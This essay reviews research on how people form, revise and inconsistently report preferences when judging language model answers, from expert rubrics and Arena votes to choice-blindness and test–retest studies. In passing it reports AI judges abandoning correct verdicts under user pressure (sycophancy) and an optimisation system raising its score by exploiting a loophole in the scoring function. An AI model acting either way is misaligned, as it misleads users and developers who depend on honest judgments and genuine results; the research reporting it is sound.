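Experts should have firmer standards when they judge answers in their own field. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five dietitians, five math teachers, and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read three requests in one of these fields, such as one from someone with Crohn's disease asking for dietary advice, and spent about ten minutes per request writing criteria for a good answer. Then they read answers from three models and spent about 15 minutes revising and adding to their criteria.

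The experts knew a great deal before they read anything. Dietitians set numerical limits on the sugar in a breakfast cereal and worked out how large a calorie deficit was safe. Math teachers specified which mistake a student had made and how an answer should explain it. The experts had thought much less about presentation, as the average number of criteria each person wrote about nutrition shows:

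| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before reading | Dietitians, after reading | Lay users, before reading | Lay users, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Being easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Some of the experts' additions corrected errors. When one answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. Dietitians had already ruled out particular diets before reading any answers, so the new rule seems to apply an existing standard to diets nobody had thought to list. Other additions were based on something an answer had done well. After one answer opened by saying the cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added that answers should give their verdict right away.

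After the experts read the answers, their criteria became more like those of the lay users and more like a set that language models had written for the researchers. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, which means fitting a few examples so closely that the result doesn't carry over to others. People who come to value the same features after reading the same three answers may have learned something about good answers in general, or they may just be describing those three.

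The study can't settle this, because everyone working on the same request saw the same answers. If different groups had read different answers, criteria that reflected general lessons should have been similar across groups, while reactions to particular answers should have varied. A group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without reading any answers would also have helped, since people may add criteria simply because they have more time.

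Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, just as teachers are advised to write a rubric before grading. Shankar and colleagues also draw on teaching, but they point out that teachers often revise their rubrics while grading. The two approaches suit different kinds of criteria. A dietitian's limit on sugar comes from professional training, so reading three chatbot answers is a poor reason to change it. But none of the dietitians thought to ask for clear writing until they had read some answers. Neither study tested whether people's later criteria pick out better answers than their earlier ones.

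### When criteria settle

*Who's Keeping Score?*, by Chopra, Chen and colleagues including Shankar (2026), provides some evidence that criteria can settle quickly. The researchers first watched 12 practitioners use a chat tool to score texts such as résumés and essays. Most discovered their criteria bit by bit, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The researchers then built Attune, a system in which a language model compares many pairs of texts and gives reasons for each verdict. Attune turns these reasons into a list of criteria that the user can edit.

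Eight experts in fields such as medicine, law and education tried Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Five added one or two criteria to the list, and five deleted one to three. An emergency surgeon, for instance, added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more severe for children. After first inspecting the list, the experts rarely changed it again.

The experts' criteria may have settled because Attune had already found most of what mattered in the texts. But people may also accept any list that looks sensible, and Chopra and colleagues warn that users may rely on the system too much. The experts did keep changing how the criteria combined into a score. One asked Attune to give less weight to the number of relevant examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning. Those weights matter a great deal in RLHF, where annotators often have to choose between two responses that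 are each better in a different way.

People can also adjust their judgments to fit an AI judge. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners refined criteria for an AI judge and compared its verdicts with their own. They rewrote criteria and switched judges, but they also changed some of their own verdicts. If a developer then measures agreement between the person and the AI judge, some of it may come from the person changing their verdicts to match the judge's.

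### Forming intent in everyday use

Most users never write down criteria. Itzhak, Habba and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge informally how well it does. Of 51 people they surveyed, 82% had done this, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judge answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% how well the answer fit into their work. The respondents were volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical and using AI daily, so these figures are weak evidence about users in general. They are also stated preferences, and people may not know what sways them, like the shoppers who explained their choice among identical stockings.

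The researchers also analyzed 40 public comparisons of models, such as blog posts, forum threads and video reviews. They found that people personalize what they ask and how they judge the answer. Two reviewers may both praise clarity but mean different things by it, as annotators can with "helpful". In another experiment, tailoring coding problems and criteria to a user's profile sometimes changed which model won. But AI judges picked the winners on behalf of imaginary users, so this is not evidence of what real users would prefer.

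In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed 11 mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with the company's AlphaEvolve system, which writes programs, scores them, and tries to improve on the best. Users must supply the scoring function, so they have to say exactly what counts as success. The mathematicians expected to get this wrong at first. One deliberately spent little time planning because it seemed "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it." The researchers call this process of finding and refining a goal through use "intentmaking".

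Much of what they describe is difficulty expressing a goal the person already had. One mathematician was looking for a few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) that together slice every edge of a geometric object. AlphaEvolve was making little progress because the scoring function gave no credit for coming close. Rewarding it for slicing most of the edges would help, but the mathematician worried that a solution covering 99% of them might look nothing like a complete one. In another case, the system raised its score by redefining the "length" of a list. Closing that loophole changes the scoring function but not what the user wants. These mathematicians resemble Dev, who cannot put his taste in poems into words, more than Ben, who formed a preference when he saw the options.

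Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, studied more ordinary tasks, including writing, programming and planning. They cite Bäuerle and colleagues for the idea that goals emerge through dialogue, but they mainly test an interface that lets users branch a conversation and explore alternatives. Before trying it, some of the 24 participants said they usually start with a plan, while others said they just start chatting and see where it leads. In earlier interviews with eight heavy users, seven said it was hard to explore an alternative without losing context or cluttering the conversation. One had been scared to ask for changes to an answer that was "90% right" in case the model ruined it, so anyone reading that person's chat history would probably conclude that the answer was what they wanted.

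### A rising bar

In small studies like these, researchers can observe someone changing a standard and record what prompted the change, which they can't do with a log of clicks. They can't estimate from these studies how often this happens, because most of the participants were specialists and many were using tools that encouraged them to revise their criteria.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes that visitors to Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors compared two models' answers and could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both were bad. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so that a change in the votes was unlikely to come from the models. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and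 it rose in every pair. Across all pairs, it rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a voter perceives the quality of the two answers as *a* and *b*, and will accept only an answer that reaches a bar *r*. The voter says that both are bad when

max(a, b) < r

Imagine that a voter compares two answers worth 6 and 4. If the voter's minimum standard is 5, they pick the first answer. If the standard rises to 7, they reject both, though the first is still better. Votes from 2024 fit this pattern. Over the year, voters rejected both answers more and more often, but when they picked one, they favored the stronger model as often as before.

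The trend remained when the researchers accounted for the type and difficulty of the prompts, and when they looked only at easy ones, so harder questions alone probably don't explain it. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, using network addresses to identify them. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so they must have brought their standards from elsewhere, perhaps from using better models. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that their standards rise slowly and aren't just a reaction to the last good answer.

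This is reassuring for developers who train only on which response won. It is less reassuring for those who train on thumbs up or thumbs down ratings, because a thumbs down from 2024 may reflect a higher standard than one from 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for this by having people keep judging some models that stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applies a similar correction to individuals. Participants rated the same control ideas twice, and the researchers subtracted the change in each person's control ratings from their later ratings of AI-generated ideas.

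However, stable rankings on Arena don't show that each person's preferences are stable. The stronger model would keep the same share of votes if equal numbers of people changed their minds in each direction. It would also keep its share if voters came to value different qualities and it was better at those too.

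## Experiments that change how annotators are asked

Arena's voters became stricter about whether answers were good enough, but they still preferred the stronger models as often as before. So people may respond differently to "is this good?" and "which is better?" even when they read the same two answers. Several experiments have tested for differences like this by keeping the responses fixed and varying how people judge them.

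### Ratings and rankings

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two common ways of collecting preference data, using 500 pairs of responses from a small open model called Alpaca-7B. Thirteen crowdworkers rated responses one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled three workers' answers for each item and checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison:

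| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: A wins | Comparison: B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: A higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: B higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, but opposite winners for only 14.2%. In the other disagreements, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. This is unsurprising, since two responses can both earn a 5 without being equally good.

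Some of the disagreement also comes from using different people. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one worker's comparisons matched the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. The score was 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives

40.6% + ½ × 45.0% = 63.1%

So comparisons agreed with ratings about as well as one worker's comparisons agreed with other workers'. Ratings and comparisons should have agreed better, because pooling three people's answers for each method removes some of the noise. The method therefore probably has an effect, but a much smaller one than the 59.4% figure suggests.

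The researchers also had people rate both responses side by side. These ratings disagreed with the one-at-a-time ratings for 58% of pairs, even though the scale was the same. We might expect something like this from Hsee's programmer example, but it's again hard to separate from ordinary disagreement. It's also unclear what people were doing differently. The paper's abstract suggests that people give higher ratings to denser responses but prefer accuracy when they compare. But in one of the paper's examples, the people comparing liked a response for its density, while the people rating marked it down.

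The choice of method still mattered when Bansal and colleagues tested trained models. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen responses with an older OpenAI model's answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. Comparisons therefore looked like better training data when people tested with comparisons, but there was almost no difference when they tested with ratings.

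### Reading and listening

A cleaner experiment would have the same people both rate and choose. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) did this in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, although their main question was whether people judge an answer differently when they hear it instead of reading it. They took 100 PRISM conversations, each with two possible responses, and used a synthetic voice to turn the responses into speech. They randomly assigned 94 Americans to read or to listen. For each conversation, participants got the two responses one after the other, rated each on a 100-point slider, and then picked one or called a tie.

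When readers called a tie, their two ratings differed by only about 3 points on average. So most of the cases where Bansal and colleagues found a tie with one method but not the other may disappear when one person does both tasks in a single sitting. The readers may also have been trying to stay consistent with the ratings they had just given.

When readers picked a winner, their ratings of the two responses differed by 42 points on average, compared with 28 for listeners. Converting ratings into choices with a cutoff based on readers would therefore turn some of the listeners' real preferences into ties. Both groups rated longer responses higher. Length seemed to matter less to listeners, but that difference was only just statistically significant.

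One response to a request for an interesting fact about fish gave three facts, and the other gave one. Readers rated the longer response 82 and the shorter one 48, while listeners rated them 58 and 91. One listener complained that the longer response "went off course". In another case, a response recommended something to watch and then continued into made-up dialogue. Readers, who could skip the dialogue, rated the response 68, while listeners rated it 34. These are two of the three most extreme cases out of 100, so chance has probably exaggerated the gaps between readers' and listeners' ratings.

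Readers and listeners favored the same response for just 53 of the 100 prompts. This alone is weak evidence that listening changed preferences, because when Broukhim and colleagues randomly split each group in half on a subset of 30 prompts, the halves agreed with each other only 54% to 56% of the time. Better evidence comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters, which fit the ratings significantly better when the effect of listening could vary from prompt to prompt. On average, listening favored neither response, but it typically shifted the gap between them by about 13 points one way or the other.

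In a follow-up, a more expressive voice widened listeners' gaps about three-fifths of the way back to those of readers, though this voice also spoke faster and came from different software.

Readers and listeners can judge the same answer differently without either being wrong. Listeners can't skip a digression, so they have good reason to mind it more. People may have steady preferences that depend on how they will use the answer, like Chloe, who wanted one poem for herself and another for a child's card. If so, a developer building a voice assistant should collect judgments from people who are listening.

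### Beliefs about the model

People's judgments can also depend on what they think a model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give a simple example. An AI system can take a safe option worth nothing, or a risky one that leads to a gain of 10 if the system acts well afterwards and a loss of 10 if it doesn't. If the chance that it acts well is *p*, the risky option is worth

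10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

An annotator who puts *p* at 0.8 should prefer the risky option, which is then worth 6. One who puts it at 0.4 should prefer the safe option, because the risky one is then worth −2. Both annotators want the same thing, so their choices differ only because they disagree about the system.

To test whether people reason like this, the researchers showed them pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after attention checks, and all of them knew their answers were meant to improve the car.

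People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video. The researchers analyzed only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. A video could change people's confidence as well as their preferences, so part of the difference may come from which answers were included.

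This context effect is reasonable by the standard McKenzie and colleagues proposed, because the video changed people's choices by changing their beliefs. It can still spoil the data if those beliefs are false. Dandekar and colleagues simulated annotators who judged an agent finding its way past cliffs to a goal. An agent that never slipped averaged 7.9 points after training on the judgments of an annotator who knew this, but 3.5 after training on those of an annotator who thought it moved at random half the time.

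Chatbot annotators might behave similarly. Someone who thinks a model often gets medical facts wrong could prefer the answer that sends the user to a doctor, even if the model's own advice is sound. This is an extrapolation, since Dandekar and colleagues studied cars and did not test language models. They suggest telling annotators about a system's known limits, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves.

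### Defending the rejected answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice blindness experiments to AI annotation. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic preference dataset. Half of the comparisons were followed by a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and participants were asked to explain why. Four of these pages showed the response that the participant had rejected. The pages didn't show whether it had been response A or B, and participants couldn't look back at the pair.

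Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of a link with the planet Venus. The page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

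Explanations like that were less common than the 91% might suggest. Wu had AI raters sort the explanations by which response they described, then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
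| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In 69 of the 111 unnoticed swaps where the explanation clearly described one of the responses, it described the one the participant had actually chosen. These people apparently had a reason for their choice and remembered it, even with the wrong text in front of them. Some may not have reread the text at all. This fits Petitmengin's finding that people retain traces of a choice but don't usually consult them. The vague explanations are harder to interpret, because they could come from people with no opinion or from people who just wanted to finish.

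In a questionnaire at the end, nine participants described the swapping even though they had never objected to it during the task. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people secretly noticed, since annotation platforms record only labels and someone who stays silent leaves the same corrupted label behind. But Wu's software recorded each choice before making the swap, so the label was still the one the participant had given, whether or not they noticed the swap.

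The experiment therefore shows that many people remember their choices poorly, or don't care enough about them to object. It doesn't show that the choices were wrong, because someone can pick the clearer of two answers for a good reason and forget which one it was after a dozen similar pairs. In normal annotation, nobody swaps the answers, and both often stay on the screen. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels to measure how much the corruption harmed them, but the swapped trials don't measure how many ordinary labels are wrong.

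Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have matched about 50%. This is less striking than the swap result but may be more worrying. Many of the pairs may have been close in quality, or the two sets of annotators may have been looking for different things. If the pairs were close, participants would also accept a swap more easily, and the swap would matter less.

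The swapped trials are more troubling for developers who collect written reasons, for instance to turn them into rubrics. In about a fifth of these trials, people praised features of a response they had just rejected. Explanations on unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer couldn't filter them out by length or timing.

### Swapping an AI judge's choice

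Wu gave a similar test to 15 models acting as judges, using 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Models accepted it more often when their original choice disagreed with the human label.

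This test was easier than the one people took, because the conversation still contained the model's choice and its reasons. Wu repeated the test with models that had stated only their choice. Four of the 15 then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The abstract describes blindness surging past 50% when the reasoning is removed, which makes the effect sound more general than it was. Six models remained nearly perfect either way, and one accepted the false claim less often without its reasons.

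Wu concludes that models catch the swap by matching text, not by monitoring their own preferences. That may be true, but it is sensible for an AI judge to reread the conversation, and people would probably have caught more swaps if they could have reread it too.

The models did much worse under pressure. Wu correctly stated which response a model had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across the 13 models that ran this version properly, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It matters most where someone can argue with the judge. A judge that labels thousands of pairs automatically usually receives no objections, though it might if a developer asked it to review its decisions. The models Wu tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones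 may give in less often.

### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues propose using the question's influence on people's answers, which most researchers treat as a problem. They tried to get people to follow the rule for choosing that an RLHF algorithm assumes, instead of looking for a rule that describes people's choices better.

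The researchers used a simple game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move loses at least 1 point, hitting a sheep loses 50, collecting a coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. They taught people these values, then showed them pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, and asked which was better.

People could reasonably judge a path by its score so far, which researchers call partial return, or by how much it has lowered the best total score the van can reach, which they call regret. Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination and there are no coins on the direct route. One path collects two coins but ends seven moves from the destination, while the other goes straight toward it and ends three moves away.

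| | Score so far | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 + 50 − 7 = 42 | 44 − 42 = 2 |
| Heading straight there | −3 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

The path with the coins has the better score so far, but the direct path has less regret. Developers can use either quantity in a Bradley–Terry model. If they assume people judge by the score so far when people are thinking about prospects, the learned reward function may favor the wrong driving.

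Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing people. They displayed the relevant numbers beside each path, without telling people to use them. They taught people to calculate a number and choose by it. And they changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule, compared with a control group that got no such help:

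| Change | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

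Showing annotators the numbers had the most consistent effect, but it requires the developer to already know the true rewards, which makes collecting preferences unnecessary. Training annotators worked well in the same game. In a new game, it worked only for the score so far, and people who had learned about regret found it harder to stay focused. Rewording the question had a modest effect for the score so far and almost none for regret, which people tended to follow anyway. When the game involved chance, rewording did not significantly shift preferences towards the intended rule.

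The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. The statistical tests treated each person's 50 or so answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also discarded 33 of the 60 people in the main rewording experiment, mostly for failing checks of whether they understood the game or were paying attention.

These results don't carry over directly to chatbots. The two rules differ because a path can look good at first but lead to a bad outcome. When annotators judge a single answer, there is usually no later step to consider, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the rules then largely disappears. It would return if people judged parts of a long conversation or the first steps of an AI agent's work.

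### Measuring preferences or producing them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This is a reasonable claim, because someone can think that winning the lottery is better than losing and also that buying a ticket is a bad decision. If some annotators judge the outcome and others judge the decision, the pooled data won't measure either judgment. Telling everyone which one to judge is like telling survey respondents whether "income" means before or after tax.

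No wording of the question is perfectly neutral, either. Even without training, people asked "Which path do you prefer?" mostly chose according to regret. If they worked out their preferences on the spot, as Ben did with the goldfish poems, a different wording would not necessarily hide a truer answer.

But the training did more than clarify the question. People who had learned the score-so-far rule then had to say which path had the higher score so far, which they could answer correctly while preferring the other path. When the researchers asked them how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, their average answer was 4.2 out of 7. People who had learned the regret rule averaged 6.3. So some of the data that fit the score-so-far rule came from people who only partly agreed with it.

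The better fit didn't always lead to better results either. Rewards learned from the trained group's score-so-far choices often led to poor driving. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the score-so-far rule, which can leave the algorithm unable to determine whether every move should earn a little more or a little less. In most other conditions, influencing people helped the algorithm learn to drive well.

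The researchers could check this only because they had set the rewards themselves. A chatbot's developers don't know the true rewards. If they train annotators to prefer short answers, the annotators will agree with each other more and the reward model will predict their choices better, whether or not users like short answers. The developers would therefore need other evidence that the training was justified, such as whether annotators still agree with the rule once they are free to ignore it, or whether users do better with the resulting model.

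More specific questions raise a similar difficulty. Annotators who define "helpful" differently would probably agree more if the developer asked which answer was more informative, and the data would be a better measure of informativeness. But the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give informativeness relative to comfort or practical advice, which is the kind of judgment that RLHF was supposed to get from annotators.

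## Asking the same people again

Some people who answer a reworded question differently would have changed their answer even if the wording had stayed the same. To find out how many, researchers measure test–retest agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that most preference datasets can't be used to measure this, because the same person rarely judges the same response twice.

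### Three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, along with details about their lives and tastes. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to these details and one without. Participants then rated one answer as much better or slightly better than the other, or the two as about the same.

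Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They stuck with 34 of the 46 answers they had first called much better (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had called slightly better (58.6%). The setting made consistent choices more likely, because people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

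Suppose that each person has a fixed preference about each pair and misreports it with chance *e*, independently each time. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 68% gives an *e* of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By the same formula, people misreported about 15% of their strong preferences and 29% of their slight ones.

The formula also shows that a reward model can match people's choices more often than people repeat them. The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves. But if people misreport 15% of their strong preferences, a perfect reward model would match 85% of the recorded choices, so the model could improve more than the comparison suggests.

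This simple model leaves out a lot, including ties. None of the 75 pairs began as a tie, but anyone who chose "about the same" the second time counted as disagreeing. If people did this for 14 of the pairs, roughly the rate of ties in the main study, then only 10 of the other 61 answers would be reversals, and *e* would fall to about 9%.

The model also assumes that everyone has a preference about every pair. Converse's assumption that some answers are firm and the rest are coin flips fits equally well, with 36% of answers firm and 64% coin flips. Asking a third time would not help to decide between the two accounts, because under both, people should give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. Asking a fourth time would help a little. Answers should split two against two in 15% of cases if everyone has a preference and misreports it 20% of the time, and in 24% of cases under Converse's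 assumption.

Agreement can also be high for the wrong reasons. Someone who always picks the longer answer will agree with themselves perfectly. So did the student who repeatedly chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher.

The sample is also small. With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because the answers came from only ten people. A gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would appear by chance about one time in six. The researchers still used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

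### Surveys and kidneys

Larger studies outside AI have also found that people often change their answers. Jenke and King, in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, a few unrelated questions apart. According to a trade-press account of the work, PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, 23% of people changed their answer on average. By the formula above, *e* would be 13%. In a 1948 election study, about 22% of people changed their answer after a month. If about as many people change their answer within a few minutes as over a month, most of them probably haven't changed their minds.

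Jenke and King found that rewriting badly worded questions made little difference. They argue that much of the instability comes from randomness in how people decide, even when they have preferences and the question is clear. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, then had them choose between A and B in four elections. People who wanted the better candidate should have picked A every time, but 45% of them didn't. This doesn't clearly show randomness, though, because someone who picked A three times and B once may have been deliberately matching the odds. People also changed their answers more often when rushed. About half did when they had two seconds to respond, compared with 26% when they had six.

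Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The 404 people they analyzed completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and judged six of the pairs twice in every session. Depending on the pair, people departed from their most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more when each patient had several advantages over the other. These figures are more comparable to *e* than to the 32% of answers that changed in the memory study, because they compare each answer with the person's usual one. They also slightly understate the noise, since even someone who answered six times by coin flip would depart from their most common answer only 34% of the time on average.

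Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's 60 choices in each session. Some people changed systematically, relying on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others shifted in no clear direction. A developer might want to follow the new choices of someone who has thought harder about what matters and ignore those of someone who is tired, but the choices alone don't distinguish the two, and relying on fewer facts could be a sign of either.

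### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to examine what each person's response contains, not just the rate of agreement. They sort these responses into four types and apply the types to people in the PRISM dataset who gave the same model output different scores out of 100.

| Type | What it is | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 | A model answers "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
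| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A model gives a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 | A model repeats the user's message word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | 1 | A model agrees that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

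They recommend that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and fix the task or screen annotators where there are artifacts. Developers would then train mainly on genuine preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to tell the types apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or compare a person's answers to different items that involve the same value. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. If answers change with the order of the options, the annotator may be taking shortcuts. None of these checks would catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean comforting.

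The scheme also has no clear category for Chloe, whose favorite goldfish poem depends on the occasion. If she thinks of a child's birthday card one day and of herself the next, her answers will look like a constructed preference. Specifying in the question who the poem is for could fix this.

### The greeting

The 44 cases in the table are what remains of a larger count. Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 pairs in PRISM, or 20%. Of those 136, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different responses, which is what the task asked them to do. The paper's appendix reports a rate of 55% across a wider set of 43,933 PRISM pairs. That rate probably has the same problem, since several models responded to each opening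 prompt in PRISM.

The 44 cases are a stricter test, because the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them by reading the content and asking, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and present this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But the pattern is not independent evidence, because they used the content to assign the categories. They acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking, and that a very unstable constructed preference could look just like a non-attitude. They also can't say how common non-attitudes are in general, because they examined only responses whose scores had changed.

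The person who scored the same greeting 10, then 50, then 100 may have had stable preferences, even though this seems like the clearest case of inconsistency. PRISM's participants scored the responses to their opening message side by side, and could reasonably have scored a plain greeting high when the others were odd or broken and low when another was warmer. This would be a context effect like the one with Hsee's programmers, and the person might have ranked the same greetings in the same order every time. Checking this would require looking at which other responses were on the screen.

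In some of the other cases, the person may have given both scores on the same occasion. After the opening turn, both responses on the screen came from the same model. One person thanked a model for investment advice and gave two identical replies scores of 100 and 50. A model is unlikely to write the same specific reply to the same message on different days, but it could easily do so twice in one turn. If it did, the person may have moved the sliders apart just to pick one of the two copies. The difference in scores would still be meaningless, but it wouldn't show whether people's preferences last.

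### The reactor

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that they judged to be equivalent:

| Pair of requests | Average rating of each | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
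| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to push a nuclear reactor past its safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The first reactor request asked how to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximize power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues consider these the same dangerous request and attribute the difference to wording. However, people on average rated the second about 15 points lower, and some of them may have noticed a real difference, since the first sounds more like sabotage and the second more like reckless engineering.

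The two app requests are better evidence that individuals are inconsistent. Their average ratings were almost equal, so people as a group saw little difference between the requests. But more than a fifth of people rated them over 30 points apart, including one person who gave them 93 and 12.

People looked most consistent about Goldman Sachs, but their ratings also had the least room to vary. Someone who thinks a question is harmless will rate it near 0, and will usually still do so when careless. The same happens at the top of the scale.

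### The harm verdicts that flip

Limited room at the ends of the scale also complicates the most widely quotable result in the paper, that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as child safety or privacy, and computed

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings)

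A value near 1 means a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their ratings would. Most people scored below 1, which suggests their ratings had some structure.

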